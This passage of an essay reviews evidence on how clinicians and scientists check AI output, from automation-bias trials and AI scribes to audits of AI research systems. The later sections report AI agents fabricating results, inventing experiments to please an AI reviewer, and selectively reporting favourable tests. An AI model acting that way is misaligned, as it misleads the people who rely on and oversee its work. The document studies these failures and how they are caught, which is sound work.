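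The trial also had no group without advice, so some of its gap could be a benefit that the comparison group got from ChatGPT's good advice. Other studies suggest that this benefit was small. Goh, Gallo, Rodman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult vignettes with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it compared with no explanation. If Qazi and colleagues' doctors responded similarly, most of the gap was harm from bad advice. But they may have responded differently, because they had ready-made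 recommendations to consult and were neither students nor the same kind of doctors as Goh and colleagues'.

To separate the explanations, a trial would need five groups working on the same cases:

| Group | Advice | Stated source |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
| B | Correct | AI |
| C | Wrong | AI |
| D | Correct | Senior colleague |
| E | Wrong | Senior colleague |

The difference between A and C measures the harm from wrong AI advice, and the difference between B and A measures the benefit of correct AI advice. To find out whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine, researchers would compare the gap between B and C with the gap between D and E. If the gaps are the same size, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right. If the gap between B and C is larger, doctors are worse at telling good advice from bad when they think it comes from a machine.

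Such a trial would need about four times as many people, all else being equal, to estimate a difference between two gaps as precisely as a single gap. Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors in groups B to E, so the new trial would need about 176 in those groups, plus those in group A. Even then, it would test only the effect of the label. To test whether AI advice misleads people because it is fluent and sounds confident, researchers would also need wrong advice that real colleagues had written in their own style.

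The right remedy depends on whether doctors trust AI advice more than other advice, although the harm to a patient who gets the wrong treatment is the same either way. If they do, warning them about AI might help. If any plausible advice can mislead them, that warning would leave much of the problem in place, and they would need a way to check the advice against evidence that doesn't come from the adviser. A hospital considering replacing a colleague's second opinion with an AI's would also need to know how often each is wrong.

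### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which physicians had that sort of evidence. The researchers recruited physicians through an online survey platform and analysed results from 105 in the first experiment and 118 in the second. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

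The classification did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians still gave the drug to 89% of patients labeled "high" and 56% of those labeled "low". At the end, they rated how well the drug worked on a scale from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took 50 (70 minus 20) as the correct rating. The average ratings were 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

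The average rating for the "low" group was almost exactly right, so the mistake was mainly to overrate the drug in the patients the AI had recommended for it. The physicians' own treatment choices helped hide this. They left so few "high" patients untreated (about three each, on average) that they could hardly learn how such patients did without the drug. They also treated the "high" group more often, so more of it recovered (about 65%, against 48% of the "low" group, at these treatment rates), and anyone who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right.

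In the second experiment, the drug did nothing and 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so treating one group more often could no longer make that group do better. Physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero for both. In both experiments, the ratings for the "high" group were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Perhaps many physicians judged the drug by the patients who took it and paid little attention to those who didn't.

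Vinas and colleagues accept that following the label might have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was a tested product or an experiment. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This defence is fairly convincing for the first experiment. A typical physician treated about 27 "high" and 17 "low" patients, so the difference between the two recovery rates has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. Sixty patients weren't enough to rule out a modest real difference.

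The defence works less well for the second experiment. A typical physician in it saw about 34 treated and 26 untreated patients. The two groups recovered at the same rate, with a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, which is enough evidence to doubt that the drug was nearly as effective as the physicians rated it. But people often make this second mistake without AI, crediting a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, and the experiments had no comparison group that saw patients without labels. In an earlier study by the same researchers, members of the public made both mistakes with a classification that they had not been told came from an AI, which again fits the objection from Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

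In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general opinion of AI nor how reliable they thought this system was clearly affected how they gave out the drug. This evidence gives managers little reason to expect that picking sceptical reviewers would protect patients.

### Finding false statements in a text

In these experiments, clinicians had to solve a case with the AI's advice to help them. They seem to be worse at a different task, reviewing a text for false statements. The 15.8% detection rate for junior clinicians that Ashoo describes comes from a study of this second task, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. The junior clinicians looked for hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact, in medical information that GPT-4o had generated for simulated encounters. According to Ashoo, 13% of them found none.

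The 13% of clinicians who found no hallucinations may have been trying but unlucky. If every clinician had the same 15.8% chance of spotting each hallucination and each faced 12, about 13% would find none by chance. If each faced many more than 12, chance alone would not explain the 13%, and some clinicians would have to be much worse at spotting hallucinations than others.

The detection rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. A reader who marked one statement in six at random would catch about 17% of the hallucinations, slightly more than the clinicians' 15.8%, but would also mark about 17% of the true statements. If the clinicians marked hardly any true statements, they had some skill at spotting hallucinations but were very reluctant to mark statements, and training them to be more suspicious might help. If they marked true and false statements about equally often,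 they could not tell them apart, and that training would be useless.

Clinicians can miss a false statement and still treat the patient correctly, because they may never rely on it. This could reconcile the study with Qazi and colleagues' trial, in which most of the planted errors did not change the final diagnosis. An organisation therefore has to decide whether it cares more about missed errors or wrong final decisions. The doctor's final answer matters most when the AI gives a second opinion on a diagnosis. But if a reviewer overlooks a false statement in text for a patient's record, it stays there for the next doctor to read.

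### How clinicians go about checking

Most of these experiments recorded clinicians' answers but not how they reached them, so they reveal little about how clinicians check AI advice. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* is one of the more informative. Radiology residents read mammograms, saw the AI's output, and gave a reason if they then changed anything. When they changed the category, they did so roughly equally often because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment, or for other or unclear reasons.

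When residents changed only their confidence in an answer, the main reason was trust in the AI. Such changes are easy to overlook because the answer stays the same and no error appears in the results. But an unsure resident may stop looking when the AI agrees, without having learned anything new about the image. On a real ward, that resident might not ask a colleague.

Eye movements are a more direct record than people's own accounts of their reasons. Dratsch and colleagues planned to use eye-tracking to study how radiologists make decisions with AI, according to a press release (RSNA, 2023). In the British eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, the AI's prompts changed readers' gaze only when the prompts were wrong. Readers had a lower detection rate on cancers that the AI had missed, and they also searched those images differently. They may have given less attention to the areas that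 the AI left unmarked, but the study had only ten readers, too few to confirm this.

In Vinas and colleagues' experiments, physicians could have tested whether the AI's labels meant anything by treating half of each group and comparing the results. Judging by the averages, few seem to have done so. With real patients, withholding a drug to test a label would usually be unethical. The result therefore reflects less badly on the physicians, but it also means that doctors in practice will rarely collect this evidence by themselves.

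A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that clinicians could have caught some of these errors if they had looked harder. Doctors in the trial scored 7.6 points higher when they saw a reliability rating beside each recommendation. But the rating also showed them which recommendations to doubt, so they may have needed that information as much as the extra effort.

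### What a high error rate can and cannot show

Dratsch and colleagues' fake AI was wrong on 30% of the test mammograms, and Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of the vignettes in one group. Researchers use high error rates so that participants see enough wrong advice in a manageable number of cases. If an AI made a mistake in one case out of 50, a doctor would have to work through 600 cases to see the 12 errors that Dratsch and colleagues included in 40. Studies like these can measure what people do when the advice is wrong, but not how often it is wrong in practice, and the overall effect of an AI depends on both.

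Suppose a reader is right in a share r of cases when the AI is right and in a share w when the AI is wrong, and the AI is wrong in a share e of cases. The reader's overall accuracy with the AI is then

(1 − e)·r + e·w

If u is the reader's accuracy without AI, then the AI helps as long as

e < (r − u) / (r − w)

The inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the AI was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. If they would have been right 70% of the time on their own (an invented figure), the AI would help them only if it was wrong in fewer than about 16% of cases. In the experiment, the AI was wrong in 30% of cases, and they were right about 62% of the time. With an AI that was wrong in 2% of cases, they would be right about 79% of the time. The experiment can therefore correctly find that AI harms accuracy, while a trial with a lower AI error rate correctly finds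 that it helps the same readers.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial at this lower error rate. Pathologists made 5,264 readings with an AI's help, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3%. In 12 readings, the pathologist adopted the AI's error under the researchers' strict definition. That is one in ten of the AI's errors and about one in 440 of all readings. The pathologists' answers improved with the AI more often than they got worse. The one in ten isn't directly comparable with the mammography figures, because it excludes cases where the pathologist would have been wrong anyway.

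Studies of breast screening have found similar results on a much larger scale. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and had 44% less reading to do. Some of them presumably followed wrong suggestions too, but the benefit of the good suggestions outweighed the harm.

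The formula assumes that r and w stay the same when errors become rarer, but the low-prevalence effect would probably make w lower in practice than in these experiments. A lower w would hardly change average accuracy. Even if the inexperienced radiologists were wrong every time the AI was, they would still be right about 78% of the time with an AI that had a 2% error rate. A lower w matters more when a single error can kill someone, because fatal and harmless mistakes count equally in an average.

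The kind of error may matter as much as the number. Qazi and colleagues planted mistakes that a trained doctor should be able to recognise. A real AI may fail most often on patients with unusual or confusing illnesses, whom doctors are also least sure about. If so, planted errors overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. But vignettes also leave out much that helps doctors catch mistakes in practice, such as talking to the patient, ordering another test or seeing that the treatment isn't working. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a hospital shouldn't treat a detection rate from a vignette study as a measurement of its own staff.

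## Signing off AI-drafted clinical work

In most of those experiments, the AI gave an opinion and the doctor still had to produce an answer. In clinics, the AI more often drafts a visit note, a treatment plan or a reply to a patient, which a clinician then edits and signs. This makes it easier to let an error through, because a doctor has to change the draft to correct it but only has to sign if they agree with it or haven't read it closely.

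### An AI that takes the history

Google researchers tested a full version of this arrangement with actors as patients. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called g-AMIE that interviews the patient by text. It asks about symptoms and medical history, lists possible diagnoses, asks further questions to narrow the list, and then summarises the information it has gathered so that the patient can correct it. It must not tell the patient what the illness might be or what to do about it, and a second AI component checks every reply for such advice before the patient sees it.

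After the interview, g-AMIE writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format that covers what the patient reports, what the clinician has observed or measured, the likely diagnosis and the plan. It also drafts a message giving the patient the diagnosis and next steps. A physician reviews the case later, on a screen that shows the interview transcript, the note and the message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

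The actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a junior physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 40 clinicians, half of them junior physicians, were also barred from giving advice and wrote the same kinds of documents as g-AMIE. Twenty experienced physicians reviewed the cases without knowing whether a person or an AI had done the interview. Another 19 physicians then rated the results.

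The reviewers sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios (56 of 60). They sent the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' messages at the same rate, and the junior physicians' messages in 80% of scenarios. The 80% is weak evidence about junior physicians in general, because those in the study had no training in text interviews and aren't used to withholding a diagnosis. The junior physicians kept to the ban on giving advice mid-interview in only 71.7% of their interviews, compared with 90% for g-AMIE. The ban matters because such advice reaches the patient before a reviewer has seen it.

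Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time that physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. This comparison across two experiments is rough, but it suggests that review is slow even when the AI does the whole interview. If the 6.7% of patients whose messages the reviewer held back also need a full consultation, a physician could handle about 1.5 times as many patients as before. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

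### What the physicians' edits changed

The reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections they read, including half of g-AMIE's plans. Yet the raters, who compared the notes before and after editing, found no clear gain in quality. Edits improved the diagnoses in four of g-AMIE's 60 cases and made them worse in 13. They improved the diagnoses in 12 of the junior physicians' cases and 10 of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'. The raters also judged that the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases.

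Part of the explanation may be that a good draft has little room for improvement and much that an edit could make worse. The reviewers also made many edits for reasons that had little to do with the diagnosis, such as shortening a wordy note. The reviewers and raters were doctors with the same median experience, 12 years, but the raters could see the scenario's correct answer, so their view of the diagnosis is better. Neither group's opinion is clearly better on whether a message needed an extra warning.

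These results don't show how often reviewers detected errors. The leading diagnosis was right in 49 of g-AMIE's cases and wrong in 11, according to an automated comparison with the scenarios' answers. The reviewers held back only four messages, so unless their edits corrected some of the others, they approved at least seven in cases where the leading diagnosis was wrong. This might have done little harm, since the correct condition was on the list of possible diagnoses in 55 cases and the next step is often a test that would distinguish between them. But the results don't show whether the reviewers noticed these errors and thought them harmless or overlooked them.

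Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up. This finding is encouraging, but it comes from a qualitative reading of the edits, not from a count of how many planted errors reviewers caught.

The transcript makes some errors much easier to catch than others. A reviewer can find a symptom that g-AMIE left out of the note by comparing the note with what the patient typed. In one case g-AMIE missed pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. But the transcript doesn't contain answers to questions that g-AMIE never asked. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenario writers considered important, more than either group of clinicians. No good doctor would ask about all of them, but a reviewer who wanted to ask one more question could only request a follow-up consultation, which reviewers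 complained about in interviews afterwards.

### Replies to patients' messages

Many American clinics use AI to draft replies to the messages patients send through online portals. Clinicians discard most of these drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. Nobody answered 80% of the messages for which the software drafted replies.

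Every draft takes time to read, even one that the clinician throws away. If a clinician uses 19.4% of drafts, and each of those saves all the writing time, the drafts save time overall only if reading one takes less than 19.4% of the time needed to write a reply. For a three-minute reply, the limit is about 35 seconds, and any time spent editing lowers it. Researchers at Dartmouth College analysed 146,000 portal conversations between patients and their primary care physicians and report that physicians may spend more time editing a draft than they would have spent writing the reply (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026).

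The fact that a reply sounds right is weak evidence that it is right. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small study in which health professionals rated replies from GPT-3.5 and from real doctors. GPT-3.5's replies scored higher for empathy and readability, but there was no significant difference in accuracy.

Clinicians seem to filter out many of the bad drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an AI system to count errors in 1,570 drafts, of which clinicians had used 132. The drafts they used averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 for those they discarded. Some of the difference may come from clinicians using drafts mainly for simple questions, where the AI makes fewer mistakes.

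The drafts that clinicians used were less likely than the others to give an incomplete answer, include another patient's data or greet the patient by the wrong name. A few subtler errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in them. This is only weak evidence that clinicians catch obvious mistakes and miss clinical ones, because the largest of these increases was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two messages in 132 drafts. The errors were also counted in the drafts, and clinicians may have corrected some of them before sending.

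### Notes of a visit

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the note, which the clinician then signs. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 American physicians used one for two months in 2024 and examined 356 of its 7,545 notes for errors. They found accidental omissions in 18% of those notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. About 5% of the notes they examined contained an error that could have seriously harmed the patient if left uncorrected.

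Across all the notes, physicians changed a median of 9% of the AI's words. They signed nearly one note in seven without any change, according to a commentary in Medical Economics (2026), which treats this as a symptom of automation bias. It may reflect automation bias, but it could also be reasonable, since the physicians found no errors in at least 60% of the examined notes. However, they could count only the errors they noticed.

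Outside audits don't yet give a firm count of errors either, so a hospital can't work out what share of them its doctors catch. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes, using AI models to propose errors and other AI models to try to refute them. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed error, depending on how strict the standard was. Changing only the reviewing models' instructions raised the share of proposed errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79%.

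People generally write better clinical notes than AI scribes do, at least in tests. HealthDay (2026) reports a comparison at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, in which notes from 11 AI scribes scored lower than human-written notes on five standard cases. AI drafts therefore need the clinician's edits.

Not all of those edits are corrections, however. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) analysed clinicians' edits to AI notes from 30,000 encounters and separated grounded edits, which the material given to the AI could support, from ungrounded ones. It estimates that about 46% of notes contain at least one ungrounded edit. The estimate is based on an AI tagger, which flagged 57% of notes, and one author's check of a sample of 20, which found that 80% were correctly flagged. Because the sample was so small, the true figure could be anywhere from about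 a third to a little over half, or higher if the tagger missed some.

Even the lower figure would mean that clinicians often add information the AI had no access to, perhaps from examining the patient or from an earlier visit. An auditor who has only the recording can't supply it. A draft may therefore be heavily edited even if it recorded the conversation accurately. A lightly edited draft may still be full of mistakes. *KnowBench* (2026) reports that clinicians kept 97.99% of the text in one company's drafts, but warns that accepted text isn't necessarily correct and that much of it could be template wording that nobody meant to change.

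### Fifteen seconds in a working clinic

The studies of notes and messages were mostly observational, with no comparison group. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in two busy hospitals in western China. About two-thirds of the 2,069 patients first spent three or four minutes with a chatbot, which took their history and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The other patients' reports gave only their age and sex. The 111 specialists read each report just before seeing the patient.

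Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading the chatbot's output. Consultations took 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot on their own and 4.41 minutes when they had not. With reading time included, the chatbot saved specialists about 65 seconds per patient, or 24%.

This arrangement is safer than signing a draft and moving on because the specialists were about to meet the patient, who is a better check than any transcript, though nobody can verify a medical history in 15 seconds. Tao and colleagues also looked for signs that doctors had copied the AI. A statistical classifier could not distinguish the notes of patients who had used the chatbot from those of patients who had not, which the researchers call compelling evidence that doctors had not directly adopted the AI's text.

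The evidence that specialists did not copy the AI's reports wholesale is reassuring, but the evidence that they caught its errors is weaker. The histories, diagnoses and test orders they recorded agreed with the AI's reports more than 90% of the time. If most reports were right, the notes would look much the same whether the specialists had caught the few errors or copied them. The researchers did not plant any errors, so we can't tell from the trial which happened.

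### Who answers for a signed draft

Vedadi and colleagues told their reviewers to act as if they would be responsible for what happened to the patient. In a real clinic, the medical boards' policy would make them responsible, and a software contract can do the same. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

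Liability gives doctors a reason to check carefully, but it may also discourage them from acting on what they find. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (November 2026) reported on research with mock jurors, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues had published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality. One case involved a brain bleed and the other a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had also read the scan, whether it had found the abnormality, and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong.

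| What jurors read about the missed brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | about 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often it misses things | about 33% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Compared with when there was no AI, jurors found against the radiologist about 30% more often when the AI was correct and slightly less often when it made the same mistake. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour. Giving jurors the AI's error rates made them more lenient towards the radiologist here too.

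An older experiment had a similar result for treatment decisions. Medical Xpress' *Potential jurors favor use of artificial intelligence in precision medicine* (2021) describes how Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommended drug dose and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, people judged the doctor more favourably for accepting it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, they did not judge the doctor more favourably for rejecting it.

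The participants read written scenarios and didn't hear expert witnesses as a real jury would. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, though lawyers presumably settle with a jury's likely verdict in mind. The more important limit is that the radiologist in Bernstein and colleagues' cases was always wrong. Courts can penalise a doctor for wrongly overruling an AI, but they have no way to reward a correct decision to overrule it, because that usually doesn't lead to a lawsuit.

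A radiologist who is fairly sure that a scan flagged by the AI is healthy therefore still has a reason to order another test. The patient bears the worry and much of the cost. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Drafts could create a similar risk. If the software keeps the AI's original, a doctor who deletes a suggested diagnosis leaves a record of having considered and rejected it.

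Evidence of careful checking may protect the doctor. In a follow-up study by the same group, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who dismissed the AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, already knowing the AI's warning. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. It is unclear from the study whether jurors valued the second look or the independent first one. Either would add considerable time to reviewing drafted work, since a doctor who forms a full opinion before opening the draft loses much of the time it was meant to save.

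The American Medical Association wants to shift some of the liability for clinical AI away from doctors. Its October 2026 framework divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). In November the association called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants hospitals and other organisations to be held responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use.

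Such laws would give developers more reason to prevent errors and doctors less reason to look for them. The effect on doctors would depend on what "as intended" means. If an AI scribe's instructions require the doctor to review every note before signing, a doctor who signs without reading has not used the scribe as intended and might lose the protection. A hospital that gives doctors too little time to read the notes would then expose them to liability again.

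## Checking AI-generated scientific findings

A scientist can often redo the work behind an AI's finding, because the data and code are still available and the finding can wait. A doctor signing an AI-drafted note usually has only a few minutes and can't repeat the consultation. But the scientist may have far more work to redo. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that takes a dataset and a research question and spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code, reads 1,500 papers and produces three or four write-ups of about 25 claims each, with the claims linked to the papers or code behind them.

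Scientists can check such claims in several ways, which catch different errors and differ greatly in cost.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a citation | A source that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim | Errors in the AI's own analysis | Up to 15 minutes per paper |
| Rerunning the code | Invented or miscopied results | Mistakes in the code, which produce the same wrong result again | Computer time and a working copy of the code and data |
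| Reanalysing the data independently | Mistakes in the AI's code or methods | Faulty or unrepresentative data | About two hours per analysis |
| Repeating the experiment | Flukes and faulty data | A wrong explanation of a real effect | New materials, laboratory time and often animals or patients |
| Checking a formal proof | Any invalid step | A statement that doesn't mean what people think it means | Minutes to hours on a large computer, once the proof is in a formal language |

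Mitchener and colleagues assumed that a person takes 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to analyse some data.

A finding can pass one of these checks and fail another. Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances in mouse brains. An expert who analysed the data from scratch found only a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance, and suspected that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice. Rerunning Kosmos's code would probably have repeated the mix-up.

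### How experts marked Kosmos's statements

That expert took part in an evaluation of 102 statements from three of Kosmos's write-ups. The experts could read the write-up but not the code or papers it cited, so they had to find their own evidence before marking each statement as supported or refuted. They could answer "unsure", but the researchers reviewed those answers, clarified any unclear statements and asked for a definite verdict.

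| Kind of statement | What the expert did | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis with new code | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | Searched for papers that supported or contradicted it | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Interpretation | Judged whether the conclusion followed from the results | 57.9% (11 of 19) |
| All | | 79.4% (81 of 102) |

Mitchener and colleagues report only the percentages and the total of 102, so the other counts are inferred from those figures. Because the row for interpretations covers only 19 of them, its true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

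The percentages also don't measure quite the same thing. For an interpretation, the expert assumed that the results were right and judged only whether the conclusion was reasonable given them. An interpretation could therefore pass even if the analysis behind it was wrong, so the share of conclusions that were true may well be lower than the 57.9% judged reasonable.

This weakness matters because biologists mostly want to know why something happens. The mouse data came from an experiment on why cooling protects the brain from injury. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane fats in the cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos presented this as an adaptation that could help cell membranes keep working in the cold. The expert accepted the numbers but rejected the conclusion. Untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%, and did not differ significantly from either group.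 Such a small change also might not protect anything. Mitchener and colleagues think that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

At the measured accuracy, a write-up with 25 claims contains about five wrong ones, so someone has to check it. Each write-up draws on eight or nine separate analyses or literature searches. If redoing each one takes two hours, an expert needs 16 to 18 hours per write-up, or roughly 50 to 70 hours for all the write-ups from one run. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a person would have needed 4.1 months, or about 710 hours, to do the work of the run. Checking would then take 7% to 10% as long as doing the work, compared with about 27% for the professional tasks in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark. This comparison makes Kosmos look better than it should, because the 710 hours include many analyses that never reached a write-up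 and that a good scientist might not have run.

### Comparing a paper with its code

Some AI systems also write the scientific paper. *The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI research assistant that can go from a dataset to a finished manuscript, and reports what experts found when they checked its papers. In the worst case, the researchers had asked Denario for a way to generate the structures of cyclic peptides, which are ring-shaped molecules. Denario failed to code a solution but wrote a paper claiming success, with plots of the results. The researchers could not find the solutions that the paper referred to, and the source code lacked the numerical solver needed to produce them. The paper's vague description of the solver might have made a careful reader suspicious, but confirming the fabrication required checking the code. The researchers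 saw this kind of fabrication only once.

For an astrophysics paper, an expert on the team wrote new code without seeing Denario's and got very similar results. This is better evidence than rerunning Denario's code would have been, because two people or systems working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. It also takes longer, and the team validated only some of the papers this thoroughly. Experts also scored each of the project's example papers from 0 to 10, where 5 meant a normal paper. Most scored above 5 and a few got 8 or 9. But the experts were rating quality, and an interesting, well-presented paper can still be wrong.

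*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) reports a more systematic comparison of AI-written papers with the underlying files. The team's system takes a published machine-learning paper, tries to improve on its method and writes up the outcome. It produced 18 papers from three originals. The team chose the best one for each original and checked its text against the code and experimental results.

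None of the three papers cited a source that didn't exist, and none of their methods improperly used the test data. But the papers cited real sources where they were irrelevant and described findings that their own figures did not show. At least two reported extra experiments that the system had never run, although its instructions forbade this. The main results were real. The invented experiments were supporting ones, such as tests of which part of a method matters, which a reviewer can easily overlook.

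Criticism could make the problem worse. During development, when an AI reviewer commented that a paper needed more of these supporting tests, the writing agent often made some up, which raised the paper's review score. For one of the originals, the team passed over higher-scoring papers because they contained more false numbers and claims. Neither a person nor an AI reviewer can reliably tell an invented test from a real one by reading the paper. Miyai and colleagues gave the writing agent a well-organised summary of the real results, which reduced the fabrication but did not end it.

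Comparing a paper with its code doesn't catch mistakes in the code. One of the three original papers concerned a program that tells images of familiar categories from images of unfamiliar ones. Researchers in this area conventionally feed the two kinds to the program in separate batches. Jr. AI Scientist often wrote code that adjusted the program's results using statistics from the whole batch, so the adjustment depended on which kind of image the batch contained, which is what the program was supposed to work out. This produced a false improvement that would have appeared again if someone had rerun the code. Miyai and colleagues say that human experts would recognise the mistake immediately. They probably would themselves, since members of the team had written two of the three original papers, but few reviewers know a method that well.

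### What the logs add

Selective reporting may leave no trace in the paper or in the code for the reported result. If an AI system tries 20 worthless methods, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If the system writes up only that one, the code will run and reproduce the reported numbers, but the finding will be false. A log of all 20 attempts would reveal the problem.

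*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two AI systems that carry out and write up research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for this and three other faults. It used a task invented for the study so that neither system could have seen it in training. The systems had to build a program that learned a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

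One of the faults was data leakage, in which the system uses the test answers while developing a method. To detect it, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test answers at random. Since nobody can predict random flips, a method developed without the test answers should score no more than about 80% when 20% of them are flipped. A clearly higher score would show that the system had used the flipped answers.

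Neither system peeked in this way, but both sometimes made up their own datasets, or used only part of the data provided, without saying so in the paper. Both also tended to report the experiments that did best on the test data, even when those experiments had done poorly in training or validation. This has much the same effect as leakage, because a test score that was used to pick the best experiment is no longer a fair measure of how well it will do on new data.

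Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor to identify papers with such faults. When it had only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. The logs were especially helpful for finding selective reporting, and the code for finding mistakes in how the system ran its experiments. The test doesn't show how well human reviewers would do, but they can't see failed experiments that a paper leaves out either. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require both logs and code for AI-generated research. A Kosmos run includes about 200 separate analyses and searches. Few reviewers would have time to read its logs, so AI auditors would probably do much of that reading.

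### When the data may be at fault

Even a perfect reanalysis can't show whether the data were typical. In the brain-cooling study, Kosmos's estimates for the 15 substances that changed most were almost identical to those in an unpublished analysis by the scientists who had run the experiment (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match). That makes an error in the analysis unlikely. But both analyses used the same 17 mice, so their agreement doesn't show whether other mice would respond in the same way.

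Sometimes another dataset can answer that question without new laboratory work. Kosmos had found that a family of genes becomes less active with age in a group of brain cells that are among the first affected by Alzheimer's disease. Mitchener and colleagues looked for the same pattern in another research group's data and found it, although the changes were smaller. They think this is partly because the two groups measured gene activity differently.

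If there is no second dataset, someone has to repeat the experiment. For the cooling study, this would mean getting more genetically modified mice, activating a particular brain circuit, controlling the animals' temperature and analysing their brains 30 minutes later. Under the rule for deciding whether a check is worthwhile, that makes sense only if a lot depends on the finding.

A successful repeat might also leave the explanation uncertain. Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, rather than making new ones. The experiment measured the amount of each substance at a single moment, but telling recycling from new production requires measurements over time. Repeating the experiment exactly, even with more mice, would therefore not settle the question, and the scientists would need to design a different one.

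### Proofs that nobody has to follow

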